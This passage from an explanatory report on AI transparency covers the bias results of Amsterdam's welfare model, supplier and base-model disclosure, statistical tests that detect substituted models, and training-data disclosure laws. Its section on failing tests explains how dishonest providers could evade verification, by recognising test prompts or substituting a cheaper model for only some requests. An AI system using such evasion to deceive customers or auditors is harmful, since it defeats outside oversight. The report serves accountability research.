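Three of the four rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants and one for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged (17.7 ÷ 13.7 = 1.29). People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

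The city then reweighted the model's training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the rest. Among applications that were in order, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in that data. In a new test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost closed, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened on one measure. The model now looked considerably fairer than the caseworkers. The claim in the register was therefore probably a reasonable summary of the city's results at that stage.

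The city next tried the model on all incoming applications, from June to August 2023 according to the journalists and from April to July according to the register. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also led mostly to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and these were hardly more likely to find a problem than investigations started by caseworkers. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

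The pilot didn't strictly refute the claim about equal treatment, which compares the model with caseworkers. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it with. Earlier data had shown that caseworkers, too, wrongly investigated women more often than men. The entry also claims that the model picks out applications better than staff do and that fewer people face needless investigations. The pilot gave little support to the first of these claims and went against the second. The entry mentions neither the pilot's results nor the earlier data on caseworkers.

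### How the city ran the journalists' tests

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' files with Lighthouse Reports, so the journalists designed the tests and the city ran them on its own computers. The city sent back the total number of people in each group whom the model had rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed over and wrongly passed over. It did this for eight ways of dividing applicants, including by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. The totals covered the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, and the model before and after reweighting. The tests took eight months.

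With these totals the journalists could calculate any of the measures in the table, including ones that the city had not chosen. That is much more than the register offers, and no applicant's file left the city. But the city could have sent wrong or invented numbers. The journalists saw no sign that it had, and most of the results agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports, although those came from the city too. The city also couldn't fully reproduce its own work, which was a more practical problem. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions stayed the same.

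### What a reader can check

An authority has little reason to make up a risk score, so an entry is good evidence that a system exists or once did. Outsiders can also follow up on an entry by comparing the stated purpose with the contract or the instructions to staff, and by writing to the responsible office to see whether anyone there can answer questions. They can open an impact assessment if the entry links to it. If the entry only names one, as Amsterdam's does for two of its three assessments, they can request it to find out whether it exists.

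Readers have to take most of the rest on the operator's word. Amsterdam's entry states that staff would get training and work instructions so that they did not trust the model too much, but readers can't tell whether this worked. Dutch entries also have no field for the model's version, so readers can't be sure that the description matches the model in use. Operators may not have much evidence themselves. In a companion study of eight national organisations, the Dutch auditors found that only three could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with data protection law, according to Gemeente.nu.

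People who run registers don't usually claim that an entry proves a system is fair. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the Dutch interior ministry, told Digital Government that registration is "just the starting point" and that the real work is discussing safeguards and risks. An Amsterdam official added that openness leads the city to keep examining its own systems. The British guidance similarly recommends that teams complete a record even when they can't publish any of it, because doing so makes them think through the risks.

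This is a fair defence of a short entry. Amsterdam's entry gives a contact address and names documents a persistent reader could request, and the city cooperated with outsiders who wanted more. The defence is weaker when nobody keeps the entry up to date. Amsterdam had abandoned Smart Check almost two years before the entry last changed, and anyone who starts there today will still read that the model treats people more equally.

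## Naming the model, version and supplier

An identity disclosure (model, version and supplier) can fit in one line, such as "GPT-4o mini, version of 18 July 2024, from OpenAI". Although that line contains no error rates or rules, an outsider can use it to find what others have already published about the model, such as independent tests, incident reports, security warnings and the licence, without asking the operator for more. An attacker can look up known weaknesses in the same way.

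Test results apply to a particular version with particular settings, so a reader who has only the name may find the wrong results. A version number, which operators are asked to give in the British register but not in the Dutch one, lets a reader see when a test report covers an older version. Matching numbers are weaker evidence that the report covers the deployed version, because the operator may have written both.

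### The supplier behind Mobile Fortify

Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since 20 May 2025. An agent photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app shows possible matches from government records. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, confirmed that agents were using it. But DHS said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. HMRC had eventually given Elsbury much the same answer.

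In January 2026 DHS published its inventory of AI uses for 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* describes this as the first official confirmation that Mobile Fortify relies on technology from NEC, a Japanese electronics company. According to ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the app sends images to CBP, which owns and runs the matching models, and NEC is CBP's vendor. ICE has no contract with NEC and "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, and it refers readers to CBP's entry for details. Agents had been using the app for eight months when DHS published the inventory, but ICE listed its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and appeal process as still in progress.

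Once outsiders know the supplier's name, they can look for its results in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which evaluates face-recognition algorithms that developers submit. One part of the testing covers identification, which means searching for one face among many. *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from the US privacy group EPIC and its allies, cited the identification test in November, two months before DHS named NEC as the supplier. Until then, critics could use the test only as evidence about face recognition in general.

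Those results may still be for the wrong algorithm, because NEC has submitted several to NIST over the years and ICE's entry gives no product or version. Biometric Update mentions NeoFace and NeoFace Reveal as names under which NEC markets its face recognition, but doesn't say that the app uses either. A reader can therefore find out how well NEC's algorithms have done in a laboratory, but not which one the app uses to search for a match when an agent takes a photo.

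Conditions in the field also differ. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the technology draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches photos of two different people once in 10 billion comparisons, and that these errors are independent. A search of 12 million photos would then produce at least one false match about 0.1 percent of the time, and a search of 1.2 billion about 11 percent of the time. CBP can raise the match threshold to reduce false matches, but the system will then miss more people who are in the database. A given search may also cover only some of the images. Even with the right NIST result, outsiders would need to know the threshold and the size of the search to apply it.

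One of the letter's main complaints was that ICE treats a match as a definitive determination of someone's immigration status. Knowing the supplier's name doesn't help with this, because how a match is treated depends on the agents who use it.

### The model underneath Cursor's Composer

Cursor, a coding tool made by the San Francisco company Anysphere, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch materials presented it as Cursor's own new model and did not name an underlying model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor did publish prices and scores. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, Cursor's in-house test, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much more expensive model.

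A developer posting as Fynn then found an internal identifier in the responses from Cursor's programming interface, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Another news site's *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* gives the identifier, which ends in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, so anyone can download its trained parameters. The "rl" probably stands for reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding good results, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch.

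An identifier like this is weak evidence by itself, because an operator can put any text it likes in that field. But Moonshot confirmed, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation of Composer 2 and that Cursor used it through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it had been "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" in the launch post.

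Before that, customers had no way to connect Composer 2 with anything already published about Kimi. A firm with a policy against Chinese models could have broken that policy without knowing. Nobody outside the company could ask about the licence. Kimi K2.5's licence requires very large products, such as those with over 100 million monthly users, to credit the model. It is unclear whether that rule applied to Cursor, because the partnership may have had its own terms.

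Even so, test results for Kimi K2.5 don't necessarily apply to Composer 2. Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model went into the Kimi base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. That training may or may not have removed a given weakness in Kimi, so a customer who knows the base model's name knows which weaknesses to test for. Composer 2.5, released in May, starts from the same version of Kimi, but *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's own training took up 85 percent of the total. Knowing the base therefore probably reveals a little less about the newer model.

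### Changes behind an unchanged name

The changes that Abraham and Bucknall call silent updates can take many forms. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, new standing instructions and quantization, among others. Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to count such changes. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Some services return the highest of these probabilities on request. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one company) and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the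 reply. These probabilities vary even when nobody has changed the model, partly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes, so the researchers counted a change only if the shift was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the published weights do. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed one. The researchers asked four companies about the earlier cases. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. So nobody has confirmed what changed. Some of the 37 may have been harmless changes, such as new hardware, but the strict threshold probably missed many small changes. The method also requires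 endpoints to return probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so.

Chauvin and colleagues also point to three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions while users saw the same name. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

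### Testing a stated identity from outside

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models often gave their family and developer but were right less than 5 percent of the time about details such as their size. An operator can also instruct a model to call itself something else. When the researchers told three other models that they were Meta's LLaMA, simple identity questions became much less reliable.

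A better way is to compare the service with a reference copy, such as the weights that Meta publishes for its Llama models. The tester sends both the same prompts with the same settings. Individual answers will differ, because language models normally pick each token partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between commercial services and their own copies over 100 prompts. The tester therefore checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source, using what statisticians call a two-sample test.

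Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used version. If both sets come from the same model, an answer from the service should resemble the reference answers about as closely as the reference answers resemble each other. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how far this fails:

MMD = average *k*(*r*, *r*′) + average *k*(*s*, *s*′) − 2 × average *k*(*r*, *s*)

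Here *r* and *r*′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, *s* and *s*′ are two answers from the service, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. (In practice the researchers rescale *k*, but the idea is the same.) If the sources are the same, the statistic is zero on average.

Suppose a tester asks each source four times to name three colours:

| Reference copy | Service |
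|---|---|
| red, blue, green | red, green, blue |
| red, blue, green | red, green, blue |
| red, blue, yellow | red, green, yellow |
| red, blue, yellow | red, green, yellow |

Any two reference answers agree on the first two words, and two of the six possible pairs also agree on the third, so they agree in 2⅓ positions on average. The service's answers also agree with each other in 2⅓ positions on average. But a reference answer and a service answer always agree on "red", sometimes on "yellow", and nowhere else, so they agree in 1¼ positions on average. The MMD is therefore 2⅓ + 2⅓ − 2 × 1¼ = 2⅙.

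To find out whether an MMD of 2⅙ is large, the tester pools all eight answers and divides them into two groups of four in each of the 70 possible ways. Only the real division and its mirror image give an MMD this large. If both sources were the same, a result like this would come up 2 times in 70, or about 3 percent of the time. By the usual 5 percent standard, the tester would conclude that the sources differ. Real tests use hundreds of answers, and a computer tries perhaps a thousand random divisions.

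*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper test. The researchers ask a model five questions, each with a short list of possible answers, such as picking a number at random. Models give some answers more often than others, so the researchers ask each question 50 times and use a chi-squared test to compare the tallies with stored tallies from the genuine model. One check took 250 requests and cost less than five US cents for each of the four models they priced. The test clearly separated genuine from substituted models in all 240 pairings of 16 models.

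### What the tests have found

Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they already knew to be altered or unaltered. They asked the models to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten continuations per snippet, the test detected a median of 77.4 percent of altered models, including quantized ones. They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024.

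Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. The researchers had set the false-alarm rate at 1 percent, so fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed technical changes that could alter a model's answers. Together AI passed every test. The paper declares that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded the company.

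All nine were established companies. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead studied resellers that offer models like GPT-5 without documenting where they get them. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting tool, which matches answers to the closest model in a database. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But another of the 11 was a GPT-5 mini that most resembled the full GPT-5. A cheating reseller would have little reason to make that substitution, so the tool may have misidentified some of the models.

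The fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model at all three resellers. Yet on questions from a medical exam, Google's own service got 83.8 percent right and the resellers' versions about 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues don't know why. Even a name that passes an identity test may therefore be a poor guide to how well the service works.

The newest study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, half of which charged less than the official price. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official service answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong. They asked each reseller and the official service every question five times and compared the number of correct answers.

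Seven of the ten cheaper resellers differed from the official service on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. The link with price could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. Some of the gaps were very large. One reseller's Claude Opus 5 got 41 percent right, compared with 100 percent for Anthropic's own service.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model. Five changed from failing to passing, and two from passing to failing. One of those two sometimes answered a question about the February 2026 Super Bowl correctly and sometimes said the game had not happened yet. This would be consistent with a reseller sending some of its traffic to an older model, although the researchers do not claim to have identified a reseller doing so.

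They also withheld the resellers' names, understandably, since they could not prove that anyone had cheated. As a result, customers can't look up whether their own reseller failed.

### When the tests fail

All of these tests need a trustworthy reference. Anyone with enough hardware can make one for an open-weight model. For Claude or GPT, the only reference is the developer's service. Outsiders can use it to check a reseller, but they can check the developer only by comparing the service with its own past answers, as Chauvin and colleagues did. Nobody outside Cursor has a reference copy of Composer 2. Comparing it with Kimi would show a difference, but Cursor's extra training would explain it. Members of the public can't test the matching models behind Mobile Fortify because they can't submit photos to them.

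Tests can also miss small changes. Gao and colleagues' test was much weaker when a provider had stored the parameters at 16 bits instead of 32. Cai and colleagues found that, on smaller models, the same test caught more heavily quantized versions less than 20 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 77.4 percent in the original paper. Ordinary benchmarks don't help much either. In Cai and colleagues' runs, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8. A customer may not care about such a small gap, but a regulator who approved one exact version might.

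A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model only some of the time. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when a provider used the quantized version for a fifth of requests. Detection also depends on which model is substituted. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers. Their test always detected the substitution when the substitute was Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 4 percent of the time when it was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra.

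Providers may also recognise the test. If they know the prompts, they can send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Published benchmarks and questions like "Who are you?" are easy to spot. Prompts from a customer's own work are harder to recognise, and Gao and colleagues' test can use them because it works with any prompts.

False alarms matter if most providers are honest. When Zhang and colleagues tried Gao and colleagues' test on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 4.67 percent of the genuine ones and missed 18.67 percent of the substitutes. If 10 of 100 resellers cheated, the test would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about four of the other 90, so about a third of the flagged resellers would be honest.

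The biggest difficulty for deployed systems is that honest operators change the settings too. Miao and colleagues kept the genuine model and changed only its configuration. With minor changes, such as a neutral standing instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 percent of the time. With moderate ones, such as a request to answer in a particular format, DeepSeek Flash almost never passed. An authority that puts a chatbot on its website will nearly always add instructions. It could name the model honestly and still fail the test, unless it also gave the tester those instructions to run on the reference copy.

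The tests also require the tester to send hundreds of requests. A company that buys access to a model can do this for a few cents, but someone who has received one letter from a benefits office has only one answer and cannot request 249 more.

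## Disclosing how a model was trained

Someone who knows exactly which model a benefits office runs still can't tell what the model learned from. Training details include that information, such as which websites the developer copied, as well as how much electricity the developer used for training. These two kinds of detail help to check different claims.

| Detail | What it covers | A claim it helps to check |
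|---|---|---|
| Sources | Where the data came from and on what terms | "We use works lawfully" |
| Composition | How much there is on each group, language or subject | "Our data represent the people we score" |
| Labels | The outcome the model learns to predict | "The score measures need" |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data | "The model had not seen the test questions" |
| Human labour | Who wrote or rated examples, with what instructions and pay | "Experts judged the answers" |
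| Computing power | Hardware, training time and energy | "Training caused few emissions" |

A list of training sources is mainly useful to rights holders for finding out whether they have anything to ask about. It doesn't settle whether the developer used works lawfully, since the developer may have had a licence or relied on an exception in copyright law.

The composition of the training data matters more for a score like Cnaf's. Cnaf picked its training files at random, so they should resemble the households that its model now scores. Amsterdam's Smart Check was trained on past investigations, which were mostly of people whom staff had already picked out. Both systems could be described as "trained on past case files", so that description would not distinguish them.

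Disclosing when the developer stopped collecting training data helps readers judge whether test questions leaked into it, which would let the model answer them from memory. If 100 of a test's 500 questions leaked, a model that gets all of those right and 60 percent of the other 400 scores 68 percent and looks 8 points better than it is. Leakage is very unlikely if data collection ended in March and the questions were written in June. For older questions, only comparing the test with the training data can show how many leaked.

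### A health score that predicted cost

The best-known example of a bad label comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that helped hospitals choose patients for an extra-care programme meant for people with complex health needs. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

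The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

The cause was that the developer had trained the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Sicker people usually cost more, but someone who has trouble getting to a doctor costs less than an equally sick person who goes often. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients, so the model ranked them lower.

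The model was trained to predict cost, and it did so well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so testing the accuracy of its predictions would have revealed no problem. It also didn't use race as an input, so the developer could truthfully have made the same kind of claim about race that the invented benefits office makes about nationality.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only the outcome to be predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

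The useful disclosure was one sentence saying that the score predicts next year's medical costs. Even that might not have alarmed many readers, since predicting cost was common in the industry. The researchers also still needed patients' health records to measure the harm. Disclosing only the category, "a statistical risk score", would not have exposed the fault, because it describes all of these models equally well. The product's name would have led an outsider to the developer's own material and to accuracy figures that looked fine.

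Cnaf's label records all overpayments, including those caused by honest mistakes, so it does not justify calling the result a fraud score.

### What developers disclose now

The developers of large general-purpose models disclose much less about training than Cnaf did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four of these concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

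The average final score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. These are the averages for the main groups of training indicators:

| Group | Average score | What companies left out |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties (size, languages, subjects, outside access, replicability) | 15% | Eight companies disclosed none of the five |
| Computing power | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the amount used in the final training run |
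| Data acquisition (sources, licences, human labour, synthetic data) | 31% | Only IBM named its licensed sources |

IBM got all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model. Midjourney and Mistral got none, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic got at most three each. The index team suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, which seems likely, but IBM's score shows that a company can disclose all of this. The team also notes that companies were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. Those companies may have more to protect. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million.

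Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models can do. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with those tests, so readers can't rule out that the models were trained on test material.

Even a disclosed figure may need careful reading, because it can depend on the method used to calculate it. Meta was the only big American technology company to give any environmental figures for training. In its model card, it estimated emissions of 1,999 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method, which accounts for the clean energy Meta pays for.

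The team had rewritten most of the questions since 2024, so the apparent steep fall from that year's average score of 58 may partly reflect the changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for saying that its language model generated text, but now it has to list the abilities it trained for.

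The group of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined in 2025 with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49, and the fall would have been roughly half as large. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 percent, and the team had to look for disclosures itself for companies that did not.

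Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its computing power, energy use and emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Cases like that are better evidence of growing secrecy than the two averages. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so the index can't yet show whether the laws described next have changed anything.

A point in the index means that a company made a statement, and the scorers had little evidence besides the companies' own statements. They also gave a point to companies that said they lacked a piece of information and named who had it.

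### The EU template and California's AB 2013

Two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" from anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), issued that July, provides the form that the summary must follow. The State of California's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024), usually called AB 2013, requires a "high-level summary" from developers of generative AI that Californians can use, whether free or paid. It lists twelve topics for the summary to cover but provides no form.

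| | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets; the web domains that supplied the most content; little on licensed data | "The sources or owners of the datasets" |
| Size | One of three very broad ranges for each type of data, such as text or images | Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers |
| Copyright | How the developer handled limits on text and data mining | Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent |
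| Data about people | Minimal information on data from users of the developer's services | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced it, by name if they are on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Dates | Collection period | Collection period and date of first use |

The EU template is more specific about the web. Developers must list the domains in the top 10 percent by amount of content scraped, while small companies can list the top 5 percent or the top 1,000 domains. They must also describe the crawlers, the programs that copied the pages. If a developer scraped a million domains, the list would have 100,000 names, and an illustrator's small personal site would probably not be on it. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted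 domain.

The list of crawlers lets some outsiders check part of the developer's summary. A newspaper that knows a crawler's name and when it was active can search its own server logs for visits. Visits outside the stated period would contradict the summary. However, visits don't prove that the developer trained on the newspaper's pages, and the developer may have trained on them without visiting the site, by getting copies from someone else's collection.

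The template doesn't require a list of individual works or the exact mix of sources. It also leaves out documents that a system looks up while it runs, unless the model learns from them. The summary for a government chatbot that searches official guidance may therefore omit the texts that shape most of its answers. If a company changes someone else's model enough to become the provider of the modified model, it must name the original but describe only the training it added. If Cursor counted as a provider, its summary for Composer 2 would have had to name Kimi.

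AB 2013 covers more topics in less depth. Developers can address several of them by answering "yes". If a developer has copied much of the public web, readers could probably guess that its data includes copyrighted material and personal information, so a "yes" on either topic tells them almost nothing new. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, points out that the act doesn't define "high-level", provides no compliance mechanism and has no provision on trade secrets.

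Penalties differ too. The EU can impose fines as large as those for a missing chatbot notice. The European Commission can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check work by work what went into a model. In California the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

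Neither law would have covered the health score, Cnaf's score or Amsterdam's Smart Check, because none of them was generative or general-purpose. A bad label in these systems can deprive someone of medical care or a benefit payment. AB 2013 does require developers to disclose what types of labels a dataset contains, but only for generative systems such as chatbots and image generators.

### The summaries published so far

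The EU duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. Several major developers had released updated models by then but had not published a summary.

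The researchers built a 242-question scoring scheme to judge the five on clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and comprehension. Readers can judge most of these from the document alone. Correctness is much harder to judge, because a summary that looks complete can leave out a dataset without any sign that something is missing.

In California, the big developers did publish summaries of their training data. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and groups the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, with collection beginning around 2018. xAI's summary also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Nearly any company with a large chatbot could publish the same sentences, so they don't help a customer choose between two products. They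 also make it nearly impossible to catch a developer in a false statement, since almost any source would fit one of the groups.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that the law forced it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law was too vague, and that it took xAI's trade secrets without compensation.

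On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the order. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. Under the test he applied, California must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

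xAI had said it was unclear whether its trade secrets would be of any value to consumers. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Someone might want to know, for instance, whether a model had trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. On vagueness, he observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

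But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end, because evidence might show that high-level summaries have little use. His main difficulty was that xAI had offered little detail. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him on the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. HMRC lost to Elsbury for much the same reason.

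xAI appealed. Several researchers and two AI policy groups filed a brief in support of the law, which MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises. They argued that undisclosed training data can hide leaked test questions, personal information and illegal material. That is true, but a summary as general as the published ones would leave most of it hidden. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force for now, and the trial court has paused its own proceedings.

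The benefit to the public and the risk to xAI both depend on how much detail California ends up demanding. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. If the state accepts summaries like the current ones, they will do little to harm xAI or inform the public. If it insists on named datasets, the summaries will be more useful, but xAI's objection will be stronger. One of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information would end.

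### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Even a detailed list can be hard to believe. Meta, defending a copyright case, identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period that it had used to train its AI. The judge told Meta's lawyers that this "seems rather fanciful to me", as Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports. The judge found the number implausibly low, but the number alone doesn't prove that anything is missing.

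A membership test tries to find evidence in the model itself. Language models tend to find text they trained on slightly easier to predict. The tester gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each token, then calculates the average surprise:

average surprise = −(1/*n*) × sum of log₂ *p*(each token, given the tokens before it)

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ½, their surprise is 1, 2 and 1 bits, or 1.33 on average. If it gives them ¼, ⅛ and ¼, the average is 2.33. A low average suggests that the model has seen the text before. It could also mean that the text is full of clichés, so the tester has to compare the average with that of similar text the model definitely hasn't seen.

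It is hard to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried several tests on models with public training data, so the right answers were known. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. A large model may be trained on a given text only once among billions of others, and text outside the training data shares many phrases with text in it. Some tests had seemed to work because the "unseen" examples were newer than the "seen" ones, so they were probably detecting the date of a text.

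The lack of a clean comparison also makes it hard to establish how often a test wrongly indicates that a developer trained on the disputed text. Measuring this would require a copy of the same model trained without that text, which no outsider has. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and recommends other kinds of evidence.

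A publisher can plant random text to test whether a model was trained on its website. It could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random, hide it on the site and keep the other 999 secret. If a later model assigns the published string the highest probability of the 1,000, the odds of that happening by luck are 1 in 1,000. The publisher has to plant the string before the developer collects the data, and the model may never learn a string that appears only once in its training data. The test also works only on services that return the model's probabilities.

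The other way to check whether a model trained on a text is to get it to reproduce a long passage word for word. A model is very unlikely to produce several hundred words of a novel by chance, so a match is strong evidence that it trained on those words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, but that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested. So if a model doesn't reproduce a novel, its author can't conclude that the developer left it out of the training data.

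A reproduced passage doesn't show where the developer got the text, because popular books appear all over the web in quotations and pirated copies. It also doesn't show whether the developer had a licence.

These tests are of little use for a benefits score, because its training data are private case files and outsiders have no texts to try. A claimant also usually wants to know what label the model was trained to predict or which groups the files covered. For a language model, the simplest solution is to publish the data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, does this for its OLMo models, and anyone can search the data for a sentence. Outsiders still have to take the institute's word that it trained the model on the published files, although someone with enough computing power could train the model again and compare.

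## Disclosing the decision logic: rules, code and trained models

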